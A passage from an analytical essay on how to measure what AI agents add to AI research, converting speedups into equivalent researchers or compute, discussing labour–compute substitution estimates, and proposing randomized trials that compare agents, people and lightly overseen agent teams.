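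The formula is safest for moderate changes in staff. At λ = 0.5, it implies that 1,000 researchers get only as much done as one researcher working 32 times as fast, which is implausible. Its implication that 1,000 researchers get about three times as much done as 100 is more plausible. The formula also sets no upper limit on the gain from adding researchers, though Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there must be one at any given time. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds.

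### Anthropic's fourfold gain

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Mythos Preview. It reported that surveyed staff put their productivity gain from AI at about four times, which Anthropic called "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it had asked the question. He also objected that a fourfold gain could mean several things, and he distinguishes four measures.

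| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times as fast would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to be as productive as it is now? |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as large would the company have to be, without AI, to be as productive as it is now? |
| Current work acceleration | How many times as long would last week's work have taken without AI? |
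| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work, such as lines of code, does AI produce? |

The headcount equivalent is calculated from parallel labour acceleration. If a company would need 2.4 times as many researchers to make the same progress without AI, then AI is equivalent to adding 1.4 researchers for each one it already has.

The meaning of the answer "four" depends heavily on the measure. If everyone would have to work four times as fast, then at λ = 0.5 AI is equivalent to adding fifteen researchers for each existing one. If the company would have to be four times as large, AI is equivalent to adding three, and the serial speedup is only 4^0.5, or 2. If last week's tasks would have taken four times as long, the gain could be smaller still, because staff might not have done some of those tasks without AI.

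Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that the serial speedup is about 1.55 for all work and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He guesses this partly because he thinks well-informed Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail would put the speedup closer to 1.5 than to 4.

He also estimates that if everyone really were working four times as fast, overall AI progress would be close to twice its normal pace, after allowing for the role of compute. Anthropic treats that level as a dramatic acceleration. He would also expect an "Automated Coder" in about 1.3 years instead of four. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses this term for an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

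These consequences make a fourfold speedup surprising, but they don't show that 1.55 is right. Greenblatt himself wants better evidence, most of all a survey of employees who understand the differences between the measures, ideally run by a third party. The AI Futures Project also cites a private estimate of his, 1.7 for AI research labour. At λ = 0.5, moving from 1.55 to 1.7 raises the staff multiple from 2.4 to 2.9.

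### When AI changes the work

A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog raises a problem that applies even to a well-designed survey. The commenter dismisses current work acceleration and the fraction of work done by AI because these measures don't account for how AI changes what a company does. Serial and parallel acceleration are better, but they don't fully solve the problem. Sped-up researchers without AI would still write less code than ordinary researchers with AI, because writing it by hand would still take them much more effort, and they would do more of other kinds of work instead.

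Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. AI lets her write eight times as much code in the same hours but doesn't help with anything else. If the value of her work is the square root of the product of code and other work, it rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. A researcher without AI who worked 2.83 times as fast would create the same value by doing 2.83 times as much of both. She would write about a third as much code as the researcher with AI, but plan and interpret nearly three times as many experiments.

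The two researchers are equally valuable only if the square-root formula is right. Counting code or finished tasks can't confirm it, so somebody has to judge whether the extra code is worth as much as the extra experiments. Two managers who judge this differently will calculate different headcount equivalents for the same agents. An experimenter can reduce the disagreement by measuring accepted results on a fixed list of projects, but the list may leave out projects that are worth doing only with agents.

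Kwa used a model of this kind to estimate the serial speedup at Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of researchers' time and that AI helped only with coding. The estimated speedup was between about 2.6 and 3.1 under a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

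The code count is the weakest part of this estimate. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, Kwa's range drops to between 1.84 and 2.08, and a large amount of barely useful code would lower it further. But any help AI gives with planning or analysis would raise the estimate.

Small differences in speedup correspond to large differences in headcount. The table converts speedups of 1.55 (Greenblatt), 2.5 (Kwa) and 4 (the survey) into headcount, assuming that the survey measured a serial speedup.

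| Serial speedup | Equivalent staff multiple at λ = 0.5 | Equivalent staff multiple at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 2.5 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 7.2 |

The largest speedup is 2.6 times the smallest, but the largest staff multiple (16) is about 8 times the smallest (1.9). A developer that calculates a staff multiple from a speedup should therefore also publish the speedup and the value of λ it used.

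### Why counting agents is not enough

A shortcut is to count the agents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates the size of a future AI workforce from tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of twenty million researchers, with a plausible range of two million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that future expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's models.

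This figure estimates how many agent workdays the chips could supply. OpenAI's count of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday also measures supply. Neither is a headcount equivalent, which depends on how much the agents add to the company's research.

Agents can waste much of that supply by repeating each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that tried to improve software for reading XML. In one run, a lead agent proposed three different tasks, but the system withheld the instructions from the three agents doing the work. All three wrote code for the same feature, and none improved the score. Later in the run, two agents submitted files identical except for one label's name.

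Parallel agents can still save time. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three groups of agents working in parallel reached the same levels of accuracy sooner than a single group, but they cost about $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single group, and some of their work was redundant.

Agents have advantages over people when they work in parallel. Trammell points out that new copies of a model don't need years of education or onboarding, and that they can share code and experiment logs. But copies of one model have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

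Agents may therefore have a different λ from people, and a company could measure it. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Suppose ten agents make a training script 10% faster in a week, and forty agents make it 20% faster. Four times as many agents doubled the gain, which gives a λ of 0.5, because 4^0.5 = 2. But the later improvements may have been harder to find than the earlier ones, which would make λ look lower than it is. Trammell says the experiment has to separate these two causes, and that researchers have barely studied the question.

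The agents' λ helps predict how much a larger agent budget would add. Converting that gain into an equivalent number of added researchers still requires the λ for people.

### Which researchers the agents stand in for

Suppose agents raise the output of a company with 100 researchers by 10%. At λ = 0.5, the company would need 1.1², or 1.21, times the staff to get the same increase by hiring. For a hiring decision, the agents' effect is therefore equivalent to 21 added researchers. Dividing the 10% gain by the average researcher's 1% share of the original output would give only ten, but each new researcher adds less than that average.

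Even 21 is too low if the new researchers are less productive than the existing ones. A company that has already hired the best candidates it could find might have to hire people who are 60% as productive, and it would then need 35 of them. Greenblatt avoids this problem by defining parallel labour acceleration in terms of new people who have similar skills to current staff and know the company equally well. This makes estimates easier to compare, but no company can hire such people.

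Agents may also lack abilities that even a new hire would have. Anthropic judged its model Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at automated AI research and development. Such agents can still have a large headcount equivalent, because a company can run many of them at once on work that suits them. Losing that many experienced engineers could still set the company back, because the agents' work may depend on those engineers to choose experiments and notice mistakes.

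The headcount equivalent also depends on the length of the project. If recruiting a researcher takes four months and she needs another four to become fully productive, no number of new hires can help with a project due in three months. Agents could start at once, so over that period they have no finite headcount equivalent. Over three years, the company loses less than a quarter of the researcher's time to the same delay. Moving an experienced researcher from another team is quicker, but the other team's loss has to count against the gain.

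A useful claim therefore names the kind of researcher and the period. "The agents do the work of 21 people" leaves out both, so nobody could test it. A testable version would be "Over the next twelve months, these agents will add as much as 21 researchers with two years' experience at the company would."

### Comparing agents with real hires

The estimates for Anthropic come from surveys, judgement and a model of code output, not from a trial in which the company hired people and measured what they added. Such a trial could begin with projects the company wants done but has no staff for.

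In an invented example, a company lists forty research projects and recruits twenty researchers. It randomly assigns half of the projects to the recruits, one each, and the other half to agents. Each agent project gets a budget equal to the full cost of a recruit's project, including recruitment, salary, compute and the time colleagues spend helping. This budget must also cover the hours of the agents' overseer. If reviewers accept nine results from the recruits and twelve from the agents, then spending the cost of one recruit on agents yields as many accepted results as 12/9, or about 1.33, recruits.

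This trial doesn't require guessing a speedup or a value for λ. But it compares separate projects, so it could miss much of the loss that λ represents, such as recruits taking up colleagues' attention or duplicating work elsewhere in the company.

Assigning whole teams would capture more of that loss. Suppose a company randomly gives some teams of four an agent budget, gives others one, two or four added researchers, and leaves the rest unchanged. The unchanged teams average ten accepted results a year, and the teams with one, two and four added researchers average 11.2, 12.2 and 14.1. If teams with agents average 13, the agents are worth between two and four added researchers. Linear interpolation between those two points gives a headcount equivalent of about 2.8. The company can then compare the cost of 2.8 added researchers with the agent budget.

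This comparison requires many teams. Suppose the number of accepted results per team per year has a standard deviation of three. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.2 results that one new researcher adds, the company would need about 100 teams in each arm, and few companies have that many comparable teams. If each team got four new researchers instead, about ten teams in each arm would be enough, but the company would have to recruit forty people for the arm with added researchers.

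The experimenter also has to decide when to start measuring. If she starts when the company approves the money, the months of recruitment lower the measured effect of the new researchers, which is right for a decision about this year's budget. If the company is deciding how large its permanent staff should be, she should start once the recruits are fully productive.

The teams need equal access to experiment compute, or the trial will partly measure the difference in compute. If every team is waiting for chips, adding researchers or agents may help little, and the company might gain more by buying compute.

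## Measuring the effect in added compute

Compute is a natural yardstick for agents because they run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. A company can therefore estimate how much more experiment compute its researchers would have needed to get the same gain without agents. Unlike the headcount equivalent, this compute equivalent doesn't require guessing how good new recruits would be. But it depends on how much faster research goes with more chips, which is uncertain.

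### What the agents' chips could have done

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips for research, all running its researchers' experiments, and moves 200 of them to running agents. It pays nothing extra for chips, so its accounts show almost no added expense, but it loses what the 200 chips would otherwise have produced. Economists call this loss an opportunity cost. It is small if the lost experiments were the least promising ones, and large if researchers were already queuing for chips.

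The company could instead rent 200 more chips for the agents and leave the experiments alone. With a fixed stock of 1,000 chips, it compares agents plus 800 chips of experiments with 1,000 chips of experiments. With rented chips, it compares agents plus 1,000 chips of experiments with 1,200 chips of experiments, because the rent could have paid for 200 more chips of experiments instead. Agents may do slightly better in the second comparison, since 200 extra chips are worth less to researchers who already have 1,000 than to researchers who have 800.

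The best alternative use of the agents' chips may also be outside research. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, reports that the company can switch chips between developing models, speeding up its own work and serving customers. If customers would have used the agents' chips, the cost is lost revenue.

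Inference compute can be hard to separate from experiment compute because many experiments consist of running a model. A workable rule is to count a model's running time as inference compute if the model is carrying out the research and as experiment compute if it is the thing under study. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment in which agents try to improve another AI system. Each run has a $500 budget for services such as training and testing that system, but not for running the research agent itself, so under this rule the budget is mostly experiment compute. The agents decide how to divide the money, and doubling it to $1,000 improved the result in three of the four pairings of research model and test that Meng and colleagues tried.

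*EvalResearchBench* (2026) budgets $100 for running the AI researcher and a separate $100 for its tests. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, gives each run 40 GPU hours for experiments and a separate 120-hour limit on elapsed time. Companies publish much less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for data on the share of AI companies' research spending that goes to inference compute and found none. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many experiments a company's agents displaced.

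### An equation for labour and compute

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a simple equation to estimate how labour and compute combine:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress here is the pace of AI research and development, ignoring the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Labour is the speed at which everyone works (the serial speedup), and compute is experiment compute. All three start at 1. The exponents add to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that people working twice as fast with twice the compute would make progress twice as fast.

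If agents double the company's effective labour and compute stays the same, progress is 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. To get the same gain from compute alone, the company would need x times as much, where x^0.45 = 2^0.55. This makes x = 2^(0.55/0.45), or 2.33, so the agents are equivalent to 133% more experiment compute.

That calculation leaves out the chips needed to run the agents. If the agents take a fifth of the experiment compute, the pace is 2^0.55 × 0.8^0.45, or 1.32. Matching that pace without agents would take 1.87 times the original experiment compute, so the compute equivalent falls from 133% to 87%. The agents would still increase the pace until they took about 57% of the chips, when the loss of experiments would cancel the gain from doubled labour.

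Greenblatt chose the exponents by his own judgement, and he considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. He intends the equation only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

| Exponents for labour and compute | Pace if labour doubles | Pace if agents also take a fifth of the compute | Compute needed to match doubled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 5.04 times |
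| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 2.33 times |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.23 | 1.05 | 1.35 times |

The same agents are equivalent to 404% more compute in the top row and 35% more in the bottom one.

The exponents can be checked against what companies spend. In Greenblatt's equation, 1% more labour raises progress by 0.55%, and 1% more compute raises it by 0.45%. A company gets equal value from its last dollar on each only if it spends 55% of its research budget on labour and 45% on compute. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same principle to companies that minimise their costs, setting each input's share of spending equal to its exponent. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for between 59% and 75% of research spending, and use 0.67 as its exponent. With that figure, doubling labour multiplies progress by 1.26, or by only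 1.08 if agents take a fifth of the compute.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a guess by a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team that the Gemini programme would be perhaps five times as fast with ten times the compute. That implies that the programme's speed scales with compute to the power of about 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5.

Both figures suggest that compute matters more than Greenblatt's central estimate implies, though neither is strong evidence. A company's spending reflects only what the company believes its inputs are worth, and outsiders can't observe that spending well. Epoch AI, for instance, could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending.

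Compute also grows quickly whether or not a company uses agents. Kwa puts the growth at a factor of three a year, which by Greenblatt's equation speeds up research by a factor of 3^0.45, or 1.64. That is more than the gain from doubling labour. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists more training compute as one possible explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration.

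### When labour can't replace experiments

Greenblatt's equation assumes that labour can make up for missing compute fairly well. Researchers with fewer chips could, for example, design smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones early. But suppose they can't, and a project takes 100 days. People spend 55 days thinking and writing code, then wait 45 days for experiments to run. If labour becomes twice as fast, the people's part takes 27.5 days and the experiments still take 45, so the project takes 72.5 days and goes 1.38 times as fast.

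If agents also take a fifth of the chips, the experiments take 45/0.8, or 56.25 days. The whole project then takes 83.75 days, and the gain falls to 1.19. Even if labour took no time, the experiments would still take 45 days with all the chips available, so faster labour could speed up the project by at most 100/45, or 2.22 times.

Economists describe the difference between the two cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per researcher. A high σ means that the company can easily replace one input with the other. A general formula covers all values of σ other than 1:

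progress = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this formula turns into Greenblatt's equation. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.55/labour + 0.45/compute), the same arithmetic as in the 100-day project.

| Change | Pace at σ = 1 | Pace at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour doubles | 1.46 | 1.38 |
| Labour doubles and agents take a fifth of the compute | 1.32 | 1.19 |
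| Labour rises tenfold | 3.55 | 1.98 |
| Labour rises tenfold and agents take a fifth of the compute | 3.21 | 1.62 |
| Labour rises without limit | No limit | 2.22 |

The two cases are almost impossible to tell apart when the change is small. A 10% increase in labour raises progress by 5.4% at σ = 1 and 5.3% at σ = 0.5. A company that measures a modest gain from its first agents therefore can't tell whether the gain will keep growing or is already close to a ceiling.

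### The evidence on substitution

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate σ. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated how strongly compute per employee followed the relative price.

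Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other. But a company that trains larger models may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so they also measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to staff because the models grew so fast, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that additional labour is useless without additional experiments.

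The contradiction persists in the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran. For DeepMind alone, where they had the best wage data, the two estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. One check also weakens the baseline result, because the estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because the data on research compute are largely assumed. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimates of σ would be unaffected if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. The assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. The staff counts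 also include people who don't do research.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that compute will hold research back. Among the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three to four times a year. They have no data on AI research itself, so they look to other industries, citing a study of American manufacturing with an estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7. If AI research is similar, they argue, AI systems that improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips would stall before becoming ten times as efficient. They acknowledge that the evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception, with an elasticity of 1 or more.

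Tom Davidson replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a rough research note Forethought published in April 2025. Davidson calculates the ceiling that each elasticity implies when labour and compute have equal weight. The table adds the gains from smaller increases in labour, calculated with the same formula.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour doubles | Labour rises tenfold | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
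|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.45 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | None |

Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible, because an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could design much better experiments, learn from smaller ones and make every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has few such opportunities. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital also changes by only about a factor of two, and the studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Longer-term studies tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise. Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

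Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson responds that the world can run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago, and that progress in algorithms should have slowed if such experiments were essential. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the sceptic some support. It suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale, and researchers could easily miss these in small experiments.

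A commenter on Davidson's note objects to the formula itself. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in thirteen years, while labour has grown by three or four. If the elasticity were low, labour should by now be so scarce that extra compute would be almost worthless, yet companies keep buying it. This is a good argument against a low elasticity between labour and raw compute, but it is much weaker if the input that matters is near-frontier experiments, because a company has to buy far more compute just to keep running the same number of them.

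Work from 2026 has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether larger models require more experiment compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human research labour but leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and notes that having less compute makes experiments harder to run. Comparing developers doesn't help much either, because one that is behind can learn from the leaders' models, so its progress doesn't show how well its own labour replaces compute.

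The choice of elasticity matters little for a company whose agents roughly double its effective labour. The gain is between 1.33 and 1.41 for every elasticity in the table, but ranges from 1.23 to 1.62 across the plausible exponents in Greenblatt's equation. The elasticity becomes decisive when a company predicts the effect of ten or a hundred times as much agent labour, or when agents take a large share of the chips.

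### Keeping total compute equal

An equal-compute comparison, like the earlier one with $30,000 for each project, gives both arms the same total budget for inference and experiments. The agents can divide theirs between the two in any proportion, and their results will include the effect of any experiments they give up for inference.

The result still depends on how the agents' arm divides its compute. The next table uses invented increases in labour, which get smaller as agents use more chips. The other columns show the results of applying the two formulas to these increases.

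| Share of compute that runs agents | Effective labour | Pace at σ = 1 | Pace at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 1.34 | 1.04 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

At a share of 40%, the company either gets its best result or gains almost nothing, depending on an elasticity nobody knows. An experimenter who tests only one split could therefore conclude that agents are useless when the company has merely given them too many chips. She should test at least two or three splits, or let each team choose its own split and report it with the result.

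Records of how much compute agents happened to use can't replace assigned splits. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs in which agents could use up to a fixed compute budget. For the same agent and model, runs that used more compute tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. But an agent may continue for longer because its search is going well, in which case success leads to higher compute use.

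### Assigning a block of compute at random

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much this changes what they discover. A company can adapt the idea by randomizing what each team may use a block of compute for. In a hypothetical trial, every team has the same number of researchers, the same AI assistance and the same ordinary budget for experiments. Some teams also receive a block of 5,000 chip-hours for the quarter, to be used either by agents or for the researchers' own experiments, as decided by random draw. Of the other teams, some receive no extra compute and others receive two or four blocks for experiments.

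| Added compute | Accepted results per team |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| One block for experiments | 6.6 |
| Two blocks for experiments | 7.1 |
| Four blocks for experiments | 7.9 |
| One block for agents | 7.5 |

The agents raised output by 25% compared with teams that got nothing, and by 14% compared with teams that used the same block of compute for experiments. The 14% figure is the relevant one for deciding how to use the chips. The agents' result lies halfway between the results for two and four blocks of experiments, so a block used for agents raises output about as much as three blocks used for experiments. The company can calculate this compute equivalent without choosing exponents or an elasticity.

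Everything the agents do, including any experiments they start, has to count against the block. Otherwise they could conserve it by using the team's ordinary compute budget. Teams must not trade blocks or lend each other chips, and researchers must direct the agents within their normal working hours. If some chips are faster than others, the experimenter should convert their hours to a common unit, such as hours on one standard chip. A company with a fixed stock of chips can instead take the block from each team's existing budget, letting some teams keep it for experiments and requiring others to use it for agents.

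This trial measures the value of one block, and the value per block may be different for ten. To learn how well labour and compute substitute for each other, the company has to vary them separately. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of both, but they expect this to be expensive and suggest AI labour as a cheaper stand-in for people. A company can also increase AI labour tenfold more easily than it can hire ten times as many people. If that increased effective labour tenfold too, the predicted gains would be 3.55 and 1.98, which are much easier to distinguish than 1.46 and 1.38. However, the result would show how well agents replace compute, and people may replace it more or less well.

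They also suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers can be used to test how well researchers and compute substitute for each other. If the two combine as in Greenblatt's equation, the product of the first two answers should equal the third. With his exponents, and labour that is truly twice as effective, the first two answers are 1.46 and 1.37, and their product is 2. At σ = 0.5 the first two answers are 1.38 and 1.29, and their product is 1.78, while the third answer is still 2. A manager whose third answer is well above the product of the other two therefore thinks that labour and compute are poor substitutes. These answers are still opinions, and a manager who has never had twice the compute may be wrong about its effect.

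A trial with small blocks also can't show whether the discoveries would work in the largest models. Agents might find many improvements that help small models but not large ones, while researchers with the same block might run a few larger experiments whose results still hold in large models. Reviewers can guard against this by testing a random sample of accepted results from every arm at a larger scale, using compute the company sets aside before the trial. Ho and Whitfill point out that a test at the very largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which only a few organisations can afford.

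## Testing agents, people and mixed teams on the same projects

An experimenter can give the same projects to people, to agents and to mixed teams to find out whether agents could finish a project without help and how much a person improves the agents' work. A trial that gives teams extra agents, recruits or chips doesn't show either, because it measures what each adds to a company as it now works.

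### Three arms and the gaps between them

Chan and colleagues propose this design as one way for companies to track automation. People work without AI in one arm and with AI in another, and agents work alone in the third. People working with AI follow a protocol fixed in advance, which might let them review the agents' output, change the approach, provide context or take over part of the task. The company reports each arm's results and the gaps between them.

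In an invented trial, reviewers accept 40% of the results from people alone, 60% from people with AI and 50% from agents alone.

| Gap | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI minus people alone | 20 points | What AI adds to people's work |
| People with AI minus agents alone | 10 points | What people add to the agents' work |
| Agents alone minus people alone | 10 points | What replacing people with agents would do to the success rate |

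METR's trials with software developers measured only what AI adds to people's work. When agents run the projects themselves, measuring what people add to the agents' work is more useful, because the company would lose that contribution if it took people off these projects.

The meaning of those ten points depends on the protocol. If people mostly oversaw the agents, the gap shows that oversight still improves the work. Chan and colleagues point out that if people and agents mostly worked in parallel without interacting, the gap would not measure the effect of oversight. If a person has a 40% chance of succeeding at a project, agents have a 50% chance, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds when they work separately is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. A mixed team can therefore beat both of the other arms without any oversight, as long as somebody recognises the good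 result. The treatment specification should include the protocol, and the experimenter should log what people actually do under it.

The gaps also depend on how skilled the human participants are. A novice may add nothing when an expert could rescue the agents' project, so Chan and colleagues ask researchers to state participants' skill clearly. They add that human performance is harder to reproduce than AI performance, which makes trials from different years hard to compare.

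The arm without AI is the hardest to fill, since many people now refuse to work without it. A company that can't fill that arm can still compare people using AI with agents working alone. If it already has results from people who did the same projects, adding an agents-only arm costs little, but the agents need the same instructions and budget those people had.

### Adding a light overseer

In the three-arm design, "people with AI" can cover anything from a researcher who writes most of the code to one who only glances at a summary. Companies that give whole projects to agents mostly want to know about arrangements close to the latter. A fourth arm, in which a person lightly oversees the agents, would test such an arrangement directly.

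In this arm, the overseer might have two hours to spend on a two-week project. She reviews the work on the third and eighth days, answers the agents' questions and can send written instructions to redirect or stop them, but she doesn't write code or design experiments. Here are invented results for the three arms that include AI.

| Arm | Human hours per project | Accepted results |
|---|---|---|
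| Agents alone | 0 | 50% |
| Agents with a light overseer | 2 | 58% |
| People with AI | 40 | 60% |

Two hours of human oversight per project add eight points, and another 38 hours add only two. A hundred projects would produce 58 accepted results with 200 human hours, or 60 with 4,000. Without the fourth arm, the company would know only that people add ten points, and might conclude that it needs all 4,000 hours. The last two arms also differ in what the person may do. To isolate the effect of the hours, the company would have to give the person the same permissions in both arms and vary only the time.

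However, adding an arm requires more projects, and small gaps are hard to detect. With independent projects and the usual 5% significance threshold, an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 40% and 60% requires about 95 projects in each arm. A gap between 50% and 60% requires about 385, and a gap between 58% and 60% about 9,500. Repeated agent runs on a few projects can't replace additional projects, because runs on the same project are not independent.

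Giving every arm the same projects prevents any arm from getting an easier set by luck. Each project needs different people in each arm, because nobody can attempt it twice with a fresh mind, and the experimenter should assign those people at random. Scores on a scale also carry more information than a verdict of accepted or rejected. Even so, a company with a hundred projects in each arm could not conclude that a light overseer is as good as a full mixed team. If the analysis ignored the matching of projects, the 95% confidence interval for the two-point gap would run from about 12 points in favour of the light overseer to 16 points in favour of the full mixed team.

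### Matching clock time, hours, money or compute

The experimenter also has to decide how much each arm may spend. In an invented example, a researcher gets five working days for a project. Her forty hours cost $8,000 and her compute costs $2,000. An agent costs $25 an hour, including its experiments, and up to ten agents can work at once.

| What the arms have in common | What the agents get |
|---|---|
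| Clock time (five days) | 120 hours for each agent, or 1,200 for ten |
| Working hours (40) | 40 agent-hours |
| Money ($10,000) | 400 agent-hours |
| Compute ($2,000) | 80 agent-hours |

The agents' working time varies thirtyfold across the rows, although each row is an equal comparison by some measure. Matching on clock time suits a company with a deadline, but the plan must also limit the number of agents, or the comparison will depend on how many the company can afford. Matching on working hours is the least useful for a decision, because nobody chooses between an hour of a person's time and an hour of an agent's time at the same price. Matching on compute suits a company that is short of chips.

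Giving every arm the same amount of money is the best default because each can spend it in the way that suits it. In the light-overseer arm, two hours of the overseer's time cost $400, which leaves $9,600 of the $10,000 budget, enough for 384 agent-hours. A shared deadline keeps the arm with the lowest hourly cost from running longer than the others.

METR matched participants on active human time in its pilot with a fixed task. This works when every arm contains a person, but agents working alone use no human time during the project, so an agents-only arm would have no budget.

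### RE-Bench and the effect of longer budgets

Comparing people and agents at a single time budget can also mislead, because they gain different amounts from extra time. The best-known example is METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which has seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, each scored automatically. *RE-Bench* compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

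| Total time for each problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

The total time could cover several attempts, with only the best one counting. For the experts, 32 hours meant four attempts of eight hours, while an agent could make sixteen attempts of two hours. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but gained less from additional time. Agents would have looked better than people in a trial with only two-hour budgets, and worse in one with only 32-hour budgets. An experimenter should therefore record results at several points, for example after a quarter, half and all of the money has been spent.

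Those agents date from 2024, and agents' weakness on longer work has since shrunk rapidly. METR tracks this with the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

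A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 27 hours or that it matches a company's own staff on a 27-hour project. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an earlier version of the measure relied on paid professionals with about five years' experience on average, who attempted most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They knew little about each task beforehand, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Researchers who know a project well would often be faster, and so harder for the agents to match.

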